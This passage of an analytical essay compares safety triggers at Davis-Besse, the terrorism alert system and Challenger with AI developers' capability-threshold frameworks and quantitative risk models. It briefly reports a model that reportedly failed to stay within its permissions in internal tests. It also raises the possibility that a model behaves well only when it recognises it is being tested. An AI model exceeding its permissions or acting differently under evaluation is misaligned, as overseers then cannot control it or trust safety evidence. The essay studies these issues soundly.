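Davis-Besse also had a probability estimate. In spring 2001 engineers at a plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks running around the tubes in a reactor lid. The NRC asked similar plants to inspect their reactor lids by the end of the year or explain why it was safe to wait. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until the plant's refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002.

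NRC staff had good reason to expect cracks, because all six other reactors from the same manufacturer had leaking tubes. But the agency thought it needed direct proof of a leak to order a shutdown for violating the ban on leaks, and nobody could get that proof without shutting the reactor down. The staff instead drafted an order on the grounds that the plant might be hazardous. They had no guidance for such an order, so they used the guidance for licence changes.

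That guidance lists five safety principles, and in September the staff concluded that Davis-Besse failed four of them. The guidance also limits added risk. The NRC estimated a 1 in 50 chance per year that a tube would break loose and cause a serious loss of cooling water, and a chance of about 1 in 370 that such a loss would damage the core. Multiplying the two gives a chance of core damage from this cause of about 5.4 in 100,000 per year.

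The agency would generally refuse a licence change that added a risk of more than 1 in 100,000, so the estimate was over five times the limit. The NRC calculated a risk of 1 in 200,000 for the seven extra weeks the plant ran. (Seven fifty-seconds of the yearly figure is about 1 in 140,000.) Its guideline for temporarily relaxing a safety rule was 1 in 2 million.

At the end of November the NRC told FirstEnergy that the shutdown order had gone to the commissioners. The next day the company offered to shut the reactor down by 16 February, run it seven degrees Fahrenheit cooler until then, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a tube failed. One NRC official called the measures "window dressing". The agency accepted them within days and dropped the order. It later learned that the assigned operator would also have other duties.

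Officials gave GAO conflicting accounts of how they had used the estimate. One had relied largely on it and thought it acceptable, another had ignored it, and a third had wanted a shutdown because the data were too poor to support an estimate. The NRC's internal watchdog concluded that the agency had largely wanted to spare FirstEnergy the cost of closing early. The NRC disputed this, and GAO found no records that could settle the matter.

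The estimate was also poor. It covered tubes breaking loose but not acid corroding the lid, and it gave no uncertainty range. GAO's consultants thought an honest range would have been wide enough to make the estimate nearly useless. Even without the corrosion risk, the estimate exceeded the agency's limits. Officials defended the decision by saying the extra risk would last only seven weeks and that they had accepted much higher risks elsewhere. A better estimate might have alarmed them more, but they could have disregarded that too, because no rule required a shutdown when the risk exceeded the limit.

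GAO recommended a specific procedure for deciding when to close a plant. The NRC (2004) rejected that recommendation and complained that GAO's report lacked balance.

The response to the corrosion was strong, but the red rating came only after the hole had been found. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the NRC had put the corrosion in its red category while FirstEnergy was still preparing to restart the reactor. A special panel gave the company a list of things to fix, including the lid, the programmes that had missed the corrosion and the plant's attitude to safety. The shutdown lasted two years and cost about $640 million. The NRC's preliminary estimate was that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

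The NRC had missed problems at Davis-Besse with safety culture, meaning whether a plant's managers and staff put safety first. In 2006 it added closer checks on this, and inspectors looked for signs such as a pattern of findings with the same human cause. But when the NRC reviewed its formal warnings about such patterns in 2014, it found that they didn't precede a decline in performance, so they weren't useful as an early warning.

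### The inspection cuts of 2026

The NRC is reducing the inspections that produce many of the colour ratings. An executive order of May 2025 required it to revise its reactor oversight process and remove unnecessary burdens. In March 2026, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), the commissioners approved changes that, combined with earlier and proposed ones, cut routine inspection hours by 38%. Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026) reports that the staff had recommended cutting security inspection hours by about half.

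The agency argues that plants have become safer since 2000 and that some inspections take a lot of time and find very little. This argument has some merit, since inspectors can't follow up everything and the hours they spend on trivial findings could go to more dangerous problems.

But the NRC is also changing the test inspectors use to decide which findings to record. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a law firm's summary, expects inspectors to record fewer very minor problems. At Davis-Besse, the clogged filters and the small leak each looked minor, and inspectors had already stopped mentioning them in their reports. A low number of findings can also mean that inspections are keeping owners careful. The NRC's commissioners have ordered a later assessment of the changes' combined effect, which should help, although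 serious corrosion can take years to show up.

### The colour-coded terrorism alert

In March 2002, Homeland Security Presidential Directive 3 created a US terrorism alert system with five levels: green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). A higher level meant a greater risk, which included both the probability of an attack and its gravity. The directive told officials to choose the level by qualitative judgement instead of calculation. They had to consider whether the intelligence was credible and corroborated, whether the threat was specific and imminent, and how bad the attack might be. The directive didn't set thresholds on these factors for choosing orange.

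The system's levels were also only weakly tied to action. Federal agencies had to prepare protective measures for each level but chose the measures themselves. For states, cities, businesses and the public, the whole system was advisory.

Officials raised the national level from yellow to orange five times before the end of 2003 and lowered it within about a month each time. They later raised it for particular targets, such as financial buildings in 2004, and used red only once, for flights from Britain in August 2006. The national level never fell to green or blue, so in practice the country had a two-colour scale. A police chief could not tell from "orange" whether to guard the airport, the bridges or the water supply. Guarding everything was expensive, and in 2003 the US Conference of Mayors estimated the extra cost to cities at about $70 million a week.

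With such loose criteria, it was also hard to show that a change of colour was justified. Tom Ridge, the first Secretary of Homeland Security, wrote in a 2009 memoir that colleagues had pressed him to raise the level just before the 2004 presidential election, and that he had wondered whether their reasons were political. Others who took part denied this. The level did not change, so Ridge's account is evidence that he was pressured, but not that the alert was manipulated. If there had been a written criterion, both sides could have cited it instead of arguing about each other's motives.

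A task force reported in 2009 that the public was at best indifferent to the US colour-coded terrorism alert system and at worst had lost confidence in it. Its members couldn't agree on whether to keep the colours. In 2011 Janet Napolitano, then Secretary of Homeland Security, replaced them, saying they gave people little practical information. The new system has two kinds of alert, "elevated" and "imminent". Each alert describes a specific threat, says what people should do, and expires on a set date unless officials renew it.

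These changes improved the response and added something like a review date, but under the stricter criteria the department issued no alerts in the system's first four and a half years, which included the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013. In December 2015 it added a third notice, the bulletin, for general threats that didn't meet the requirements for an alert.

Adding probabilities to the old colour ratings would have done little to improve them, because city officials told of a 3% chance of an attack somewhere in the country that month would still not have known what to protect.

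### The launch constraint on the shuttle

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two booster rockets. Each joint had two rubber O-rings to seal it, a main ring and a backup.

According to the Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, NASA had already imposed a launch constraint because of this problem. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, imposed it in mid-1985 after engineers discovered that gas on an April flight had burned through the main ring of one joint and damaged the backup. Before each flight, someone had to resolve the problem or formally waive the constraint, and Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. The senior officials who approved Challenger's launch didn't know about the constraint or the waivers.

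The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that Mulloy and his colleagues were following the rules. Engineers had first seen gas damage to a ring in 1981, although their design allowed for none. They investigated, found reasons to think that the joint would still seal, and recorded the risk as acceptable. The shuttle flew again and came back safely, so the next case of similar damage seemed normal. Slightly worse damage then needed only a slightly larger allowance. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. Each waiver recorded that somebody had considered the problem, but the process did not require anyone to check how far the allowance had grown since 1981.

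Not everyone had come to see the damage as normal. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned his managers in writing that a failed joint could cost lives. But the next month his company told NASA it was safe to keep flying while engineers worked on a better joint. This fits Vaughan's account fairly well, since people worried about the joint could still accept one more flight.

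The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, criticised the reasoning behind these allowances in his appendix to its report. Gas had eroded one ring a third of the way through, and managers described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the rings weren't supposed to erode at all, so the erosion was a sign that something was wrong, not a measure of safety.

### Two estimates a thousand times apart

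Feynman also asked people at NASA how likely they were to lose a shuttle and its crew on any one flight. Their answers ranged from about 1 in 100, given by working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, given by managers. He pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

Before the Challenger accident, the shuttle had flown too few times to settle the disagreement. With a 1-in-100 risk of loss per flight, it had a 79% chance of surviving the 24 flights before Challenger's last. Other rockets provided better evidence. Feynman reports that a safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets and found 121 failures, or about 1 in 25. The officer thought that special care might get the rate below 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, so the engineers' estimate was much closer than management's.

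The gap between the estimates was large enough to affect decisions. If postponing a launch costs $1 million and losing a shuttle costs $3 billion (invented figures that leave out the crew), a postponement that removed the whole risk would be worthwhile if the probability of loss were above 1 in 3,000. The engineers' estimate is well above that and the managers' is far below it. But waiting a day for warmer weather could remove only the risk that came from the cold, and neither estimate was for that risk alone.

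The night before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, NASA and Thiokol discussed the cold by telephone. Thiokol's engineers recommended not launching below 53°F, the temperature of the joints on the coldest earlier flight, because cold rubber seals more slowly. NASA's managers objected that one of the warmest flights had also had a damaged joint, and that the existing limit for air temperature was 31°F. Mulloy complained about changing the launch criteria so late. Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion, overruled their engineers and recommended launching.

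Boisjoly later testified that NASA had asked him to quantify his concerns, but he could say only that the conditions were "away from goodness". Vaughan sees this as central, because people in NASA's engineering culture expected arguments to be backed by data and treated his as a feeling. In this case, the demand for numbers contributed to a sound warning being overruled.

### Would a better number have stopped the launch?

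The figures Boisjoly needed were in the company's own records. The engineers had looked mainly at flights with damaged rings, which showed no clear pattern. The Rogers Commission added the undamaged flights and found that all four flights with joints at 63°F or colder had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or warmer. This simple count doesn't give a probability of disaster, but it would have answered the objection about the warm flight.

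Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) later used the records available before the launch to estimate the chance that a joint would fail catastrophically. They put it at 13% or more at 31°F and about 2% at 60°F. With the invented costs above, waiting for a 60°F day would have been worth about $330 million. The statistician Michael Lavine objected that no flight had been colder than 53°F, so a figure for 31°F depends heavily on the choice of model. He was right, but that doesn't justify the launch. Even if the cold had added only a tenth of a percentage point to the risk, waiting a day would still have been worth $3 million.

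I think a number like this probably would have changed the decision, because the managers were asking for one and it was far from any reasonable threshold. But someone would have had to calculate it in one evening and believe it over an official estimate of 1 in 100,000. A rule against flying outside the range of past experience would have worked without any calculation. Thiokol's engineers initially proposed this rule, but their position was weak because they had to propose it the night before the launch instead of finding it already written down.

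At Davis-Besse, the NRC's risk estimate was already too high, so a better estimate would have been less useful than a rule requiring a shutdown whenever the estimate passed the limit. Such a rule would have closed the plant seven weeks earlier. It would have done nothing about the years of corrosion before that, which needed a more sensitive trigger for acting on leaks.

In both cases, the people who wanted to stop had to prove the danger. The NRC wanted proof that there was a leak, which it could get only by shutting the plant down. Thiokol's head of engineering told the Rogers Commission that he felt he had to prove the boosters weren't ready, when normally he had to prove that they were. A trigger is most useful when it reverses that burden, so that the plant closes or the launch waits unless somebody shows that it is safe to continue.

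If triggers were impossible to waive, managers might never use them because of the delay or expense that could follow. If Mulloy had been unable to lift his launch constraint, it would have grounded the shuttle until engineers had redesigned the joint, which took more than two and a half years after the accident. NRC managers similarly hesitated to put plants on a list that could cost their owners hundreds of millions of dollars.

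Making each waiver harder to get than the one before would be more practical. For example, Mulloy could have approved the first alone, the second could have needed the signature of someone who wasn't responsible for the launch schedule, and the third could have had to go to the officials who approved the launch. Those officials would then have known about the joint for months by the time Challenger was on the pad.

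## How do AI developers' safety frameworks reach decisions without estimates of risk?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety frameworks with the same basic design. Each company describes in words the abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon. These descriptions are called capability thresholds. Staff test new models, senior people judge from the results whether a model has reached a threshold, and the company applies stronger safeguards if it has. Nobody has to estimate how likely the model is to cause a disaster.

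Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and Axios reported in August 2026 that the company planned to rewrite its safety rules again. Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The table compares how these versions treat biological weapons.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
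|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats (rated "High") | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale |
| What follows | Filters on the model's answers, checks on trusted users, and protection against theft | Safeguards before release, and during development too at the higher "Critical" rating | Tighter security, and a written case for safety before release |
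| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by a safety group | A governance body inside the company |

None of these thresholds includes a probability. Google DeepMind refers to expected harm but gives no figure for it. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so it quantifies only severity.

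The frameworks also lack anything as definite as the painted line at the hypothetical dam. Anthropic used to specify its tests in advance, but stopped in October 2024 because a fixed test might miss a new danger or be stricter than the threshold itself. Its staff now have to argue that a model is far enough from the threshold. Anthropic accepts that this is a problem because companies may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument.

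### Where the numbers are

Before releasing its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model), people who had only the internet scored 25% on average, and people who also had the model scored 63%. To turn this measured indicator into a probability of an attack, someone would need to know how many people want such a weapon, how many of them give up for lack of expertise, and how much a better plan helps in the laboratory.

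Anthropic's first policy also had a numerical safety margin. Its tests were supposed to give warning while a model was still a factor of six below a danger level, measured in computing power adjusted for efficiency. But the company's methods couldn't support such predictions with confidence, according to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the figure with more general requirements, but added that quantitative predictions "may become necessary" in future.

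Test scores stop being useful when every new model does well on the test. In February 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the work of its entry-level researchers. The model was already close to the top score on most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. People who work with a model can see its mistakes, and experts on rare disasters lack that kind of feedback. But the survey was weak evidence for a decision about a catastrophe, because it was small and the employees had a stake in the answer.

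Anthropic said at the time that ruling out this threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already promised to publish a report on the risk of sabotage for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not it crossed the threshold. This was a sensible way to make the decision depend less on an uncertain classification.

Since February 2026 Anthropic has also had to publish Risk Reports every three to six months. It announced them as reports that "quantify risk", but its policy requires only an overall assessment, which need not include a probability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August states its main claims in words rather than numbers. It concludes that severe misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, is "very unlikely" to pervade a model's behaviour without anyone knowing,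 and that if it did, the company would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

The two claims together imply a probability, but readers could reasonably disagree about its value. Someone who takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely" to mean 80% gets a 0.2% chance of catastrophe from this cause. Someone who takes them to mean 5% and 60% gets 2%, ten times as high. The report has a section of definitions, but Budescu and colleagues found that most readers of climate reports misread such phrases even when they could look up the meaning.

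Anthropic supports its conclusion that hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" with four lines of evidence, each of which shows only that it is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if they are independent. But if a model behaved well only when it recognised that it was being tested, that could undermine more than one of them, just as one careless technician could disable both valves at the ammonia plant. Anthropic lists awareness of tests among the report's limitations.

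Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objects more generally to treating AI risk as a number. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that AI is not a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what developers do. This is a good objection to a single unconditional figure, but not to estimates in general. A dam's chance of failure also depends on whether the owner lowers the reservoir, and an engineer can estimate it for both cases.

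### Safeguards adopted as a precaution

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These included filters that block answers about biological and chemical weapons, and stronger protection against theft of the model. The company hadn't established that Opus 4 had reached the threshold for ASL-3. It had ruled this out for every earlier model but could not do so for Opus 4, so it applied the safeguards.

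OpenAI reasoned the same way two months later. It rated ChatGPT agent, which can use a computer to carry out tasks, as "High" in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The rating led to extra monitoring and filters.

A more expensive case came in August 2026, when OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra would reach "Critical" in cybersecurity. Reuters reported that the company had paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated the model Critical, the first time it had given any model that rating. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The more widely released version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, although some customers would presumably have paid to have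 them answered.

All three cases support the weak form of the claim that structure is enough, because in each a label changed what a company did without an estimate of the probability of harm. They also show the advantage of reversing the burden of proof. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission wanted direct proof of a leak at Davis-Besse before it would order a shutdown, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI acted because they couldn't show that their models were below the threshold.

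If the safeguards were cheap compared with a catastrophe, the companies could do without an estimate, because the cost-loss rule favours a cheap precaution across a wide range of probabilities. Anthropic also found it fairly easy to follow its own rule because it had a response ready. It had published an outline of its planned ASL-3 safeguards seven months earlier, and it released the model on the day it announced the safeguards. None of the three cases required a company to give up a product altogether, so they are a milder test than grounding the space shuttle would have been.

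Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard eight days before it had to meet it. Version 2.2 of its policy, effective from 14 May 2025, no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The UK Ministry of Defence warns its project teams about this temptation to change criteria before having to meet them. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round the filters, and that few employees were able to steal a model. That may well be right, but outsiders would have had more reason to trust the change if Anthropic had made it a year earlier.

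Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have restricted Astra sooner, later or not at all if it had needed a risk estimate first. Nobody has shown how many attacks the safeguards prevented, or whether spending the same money elsewhere would have prevented more harm.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, made a much more demanding commitment. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still required the company to have the specified safeguards in place before deploying a model that had passed a threshold. Version 3.0 removed the unconditional pledge in February 2026.

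Anthropic gives a collective action problem as its reason, since the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. It now separates the safeguards it expects to adopt whatever others do from stronger ones that it recommends to the whole industry but won't promise to adopt alone.

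It has kept some commitments that depend on its competitors. Its promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that have crossed the threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| There is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
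| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these situations requires a delay in a close race in which even one competitor has weak safeguards. Such a race is probably the normal case. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that, in Amodei's view, the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but it could still decide not to.

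The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He sees flexibility as the new policy's basic principle. A defender could answer that the company would have abandoned the pledge as soon as keeping it became expensive, so the pledge gave people false comfort and it was better to withdraw it openly. The company dropped the pledge before that happened, so nobody can say whether it would have kept it.

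Anthropic's argument for the change is easier to judge with numbers. Suppose AI has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe this year, and one company's models account for 0.5 percentage points of it. If the company paused and its competitors' models added 0.4 points of risk as they took over its customers, the pause would reduce the total risk by only 0.1 points, and if they added 0.6 points, it would increase the total risk by 0.1 points.

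These figures are invented, but the company's reasoning depends on quantities like them. Under the old policy, staff only had to check whether the safeguards were in place. To know whether a pause would do more good than harm, they now have to judge how much risk each developer adds and how competitors would react. Anthropic therefore needs risk estimates more than it did before it replaced the fixed trigger with this comparison.

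The new policy partly makes up for this with procedure. If the company decides that risk from the whole industry is high, and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that others would cause much of that risk anyway, it must explain in its Risk Report how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what benefits justify the risk. When that argument plays a major part in the decision, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to oversee the company, as well as from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. This is stricter than the rule that let the manager of the shuttle's boosters waive his own launch constraint six times, but everyone who decides is still part of the company's own governance.

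### A threshold at double speed

The threshold for automating AI research is the most numerical one in Anthropic's policy. A company that crosses it might improve its models so fast that other dangerous abilities appear before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It will also do so if AI capabilities are improving twice as fast as they would without AI's help, provided that automation is plausibly a substantial cause and progress seems likely to accelerate further.

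Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain, so a year at twice that rate would bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. The baseline must be the fastest progress that the company saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed significantly.

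Even with these figures, people disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. The company revised the definition in April and again in July 2026, conceding that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". In its August Risk Report it put the acceleration at less than double. The journalist Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unpublished version. METR thought the company had plausibly crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

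In the same review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. Someone can believe that a model has reached the threshold and still think harm is unlikely, because the threshold is an early warning about what models can do. Later models that have reached the same threshold might pose a much higher risk if they are more capable and the safeguards haven't improved.

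METR wrote this review as part of a larger assessment, for which it spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Its best guess for October was that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Because the threshold falls inside the range, the estimate couldn't settle whether the company had crossed it, but it still showed that the company was close enough to prepare for crossing it.

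Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster.

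On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. In the filing, which Zinner quotes, the company bases this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, rather than on what it has observed in current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for its newest released model that it didn't appear to meet the threshold. The policy allows this because it covers progress that the company will "observe or expect".

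Letting staff act on expectations avoids one of the mistakes at Davis-Besse, where the leak stayed far below a fixed limit while the damage grew. By the time faster progress shows up in test results, the research behind it has already happened. But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement, and Anthropic hasn't said publicly which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects from them.

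Much of the response was already under way. Anthropic had planned ambitious research on security, records of all its critical AI development, and checks on how its models behave, and had launched the security projects by April. It had also promised to build a system that finds ways round its safeguards better than all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it reached this goal for biological weapons on 6 October, almost three months early. A more clearly new duty is to get an outside review of any Risk Report that covers such models and has significant redactions. The policy doesn't require a pause at this threshold unless one of the situations involving competitors applies.

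### Restraint that no threshold required

Less than three weeks later, Amodei announced Anthropic had put off training its next model from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company will also wait 14 days before it uses a new model to improve later ones. Amodei recommends that the industry wait 60 to 90 days. He said no safety incident had caused the delay, and that it would continue if he wasn't satisfied with the company's progress on safety and security by January.

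The threshold may have influenced this decision, but Amodei described the delay as a proactive step towards a higher standard. Mathur reports that the company is moving more than 100 extra employees to safety work and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. These steps are substantial, but the company took them voluntarily and could reverse them. There is no published test of what would satisfy Amodei in January.

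OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is also hard to attribute to a written rule. In late September the Wall Street Journal reported, according to Reuters, that the company had shelved the model's planned October release. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it had permission to do. OpenAI's capability thresholds concern what a model can do, such as break into well-defended computers, whereas these tests concerned what a model tends to do. A model in the same family already had a Critical rating, so OpenAI had reason to demand strong safeguards, and a model that exceeds its permissions could weaken them. A rule about safeguards could therefore have led to the decision, but the reported facts fit a judgement by senior staff at least as well.

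Anthropic made a similar judgement when it decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. According to the unofficial notes *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, it withheld the model because of its ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the policy didn't require the decision. This is plausible, since none of the policy's four current thresholds is about cyberattacks.

These decisions suggest that companies sometimes do more than their triggers require. They also show that the triggers miss dangers the companies themselves consider serious enough to hold back a model. If companies rely on judgement to fill such gaps, the public's protection depends on who is in charge and how much competition they face, a dependence that written frameworks are meant to prevent.

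### An outside assessment of twelve frameworks

In December 2025 researchers at SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria and gives a quotation and a reason for each score. The criteria are adapted from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it decides who is responsible.

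Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The researchers also calculated the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice in the group for each criterion.

| Area | Median company | Best practice from all twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

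A company could therefore improve its governance a good deal by copying its competitors. Copying would help least with analysing risk, where the best available practices combined score only 39%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, the highest risk they will accept.

That last result doesn't prove that the companies need numbers. The criteria follow Campos and colleagues' framework, and some of the same people worked on both. The framework asks companies to express their tolerance as a probability and a severity, so a company that relies on categories will get a low score however well its categories work. The researchers scored companies on whether they had made written commitments, not on how good those commitments were or what the companies did in practice. They also finished before Anthropic rewrote its policy and the Astra decisions were made.

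The researchers criticise vague thresholds as well as missing probabilities. Companies often set thresholds with words like "severe" or "acceptable" and give no measurable condition, whether in numbers or in words. A dam plan that told the inspector to act when seepage was "unacceptable" would have the same fault, and a painted line would fix it without any probability. The researchers found similar vagueness about responses, since most companies promise only that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development. Several also measure their risk against competitors' models, which could let standards fall across the industry without any one company appearing to fall behind.

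California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate that framework, though it isn't clear what counts as a violation. A regulator would find it much easier to prove that a company had exceeded a stated limit than that it had accepted an "unacceptable" risk. The fines therefore give companies a reason to keep their commitments, but also to word them so that violations are hard to prove.

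## Would numerical risk models improve AI developers' decisions?

A regulator can show that a company exceeded a risk limit only if someone can estimate the risk. In December 2025 SaferAI, the organisation that scored the twelve companies' frameworks, published a method for making such estimates and applied it to cyberattacks.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) argues against capability thresholds because they measure a source of harm instead of the harm. An AI system's score on a hacking test doesn't show how many criminals would use the system, whom they would attack or how much they would gain from it. A company that strengthens its safeguards after a worrying score therefore can't tell how much risk it has removed, or whether it has removed enough. Testing abilities one at a time can also miss dangers that arise when criminals use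 several abilities together.

They also complain that claims using words such as "significantly" are hard to prove wrong. A company that predicts a significant rise in ransomware losses can claim to have been right whether losses rise by 30% or 300%. If it predicts a tenfold rise and losses barely change, it has to find out what was wrong with its reasoning. This is a good argument for precise predictions, but the dam's painted line is also precise, and it isn't a risk estimate.

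### A chain of events for ransomware

In this method, analysts choose scenarios, break each one into parts, estimate the risk without AI, choose tests of AI ability, estimate how AI would change each part, and combine the results. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states.

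In the one scenario set out in full, a gang of about ten people breaks into a firm with 75 to 250 employees through a known flaw in its software. The gang copies the firm's data, encrypts its files, and demands money to unlock the files and keep the data private. The expected annual loss is the product of four factors.

| Factor | Estimate without AI | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 10 | A count of ransomware users, narrowed down by assumed shares |
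| Attempts per gang in a year | 200 | Working hours, past successes and the income a gang needs |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | Nine steps that can each fail |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | Industry surveys of ransoms and recovery costs |

Multiplying these gives about $102 million a year.

The estimate of ten gangs shows how much judgement goes into such a figure. Murray and colleagues start with about 700 individuals and groups that rent ransomware from its developers, and assume that 200 of these are gangs of the right size. They then assume that 40% of the gangs attack firms of this size, 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of those remaining get in through software flaws. Published figures for how often ransomware attacks involve data theft range from 30% to 96%, partly because they measure different things. Replacing the second 40% with 90% would more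 than double the number of gangs. The published range for the number of gangs is accordingly wide, from 1 to 40.

The chance of success is the product of nine probabilities. The gang has to get in (60%), run its own code (50%), gain administrator rights (70%), explore the network (85%), spread to other machines (65%), gather data (90%), stay in contact with its software (90%), copy the data out (85%) and encrypt the files (80%).

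Each probability assumes that the gang has completed the previous step, so the calculation doesn't require the steps to be independent. This avoids the mistake with the two valves at the ammonia plant, provided the estimators account for the gang's earlier success. A gang that has already got in has probably found a badly defended firm, so its chance of completing the next step should be higher than at an average firm.

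Hardly anyone publishes data on failed attacks, so these probabilities are mostly informed guesses. For the second step, the analysts estimated a probability of 50%, with a range from 20% to 90%, after looking at how many firms have antivirus and monitoring software. A cybersecurity expert reviewed each risk model. To test this safeguard, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert and did not show that the other nine probabilities were accurate.

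The analysts also checked the total against outside data. If everyone who rents ransomware earned as much per person as these gangs, ransoms worldwide would come to about $600 million a year, reasonably close to the $813 million reported for 2024. However, errors in different factors could cancel out in the total. The figures for attempts are slightly inconsistent. Two of the three calculations behind them, which gave 350 and 400 attempts a year, assumed a 10% chance of success. Using the final 6.4% would raise those results to about 550 and 625. The analysts chose 200 because they gave more weight to the third, which was based on working hours and produced 150.

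### Estimating what AI adds

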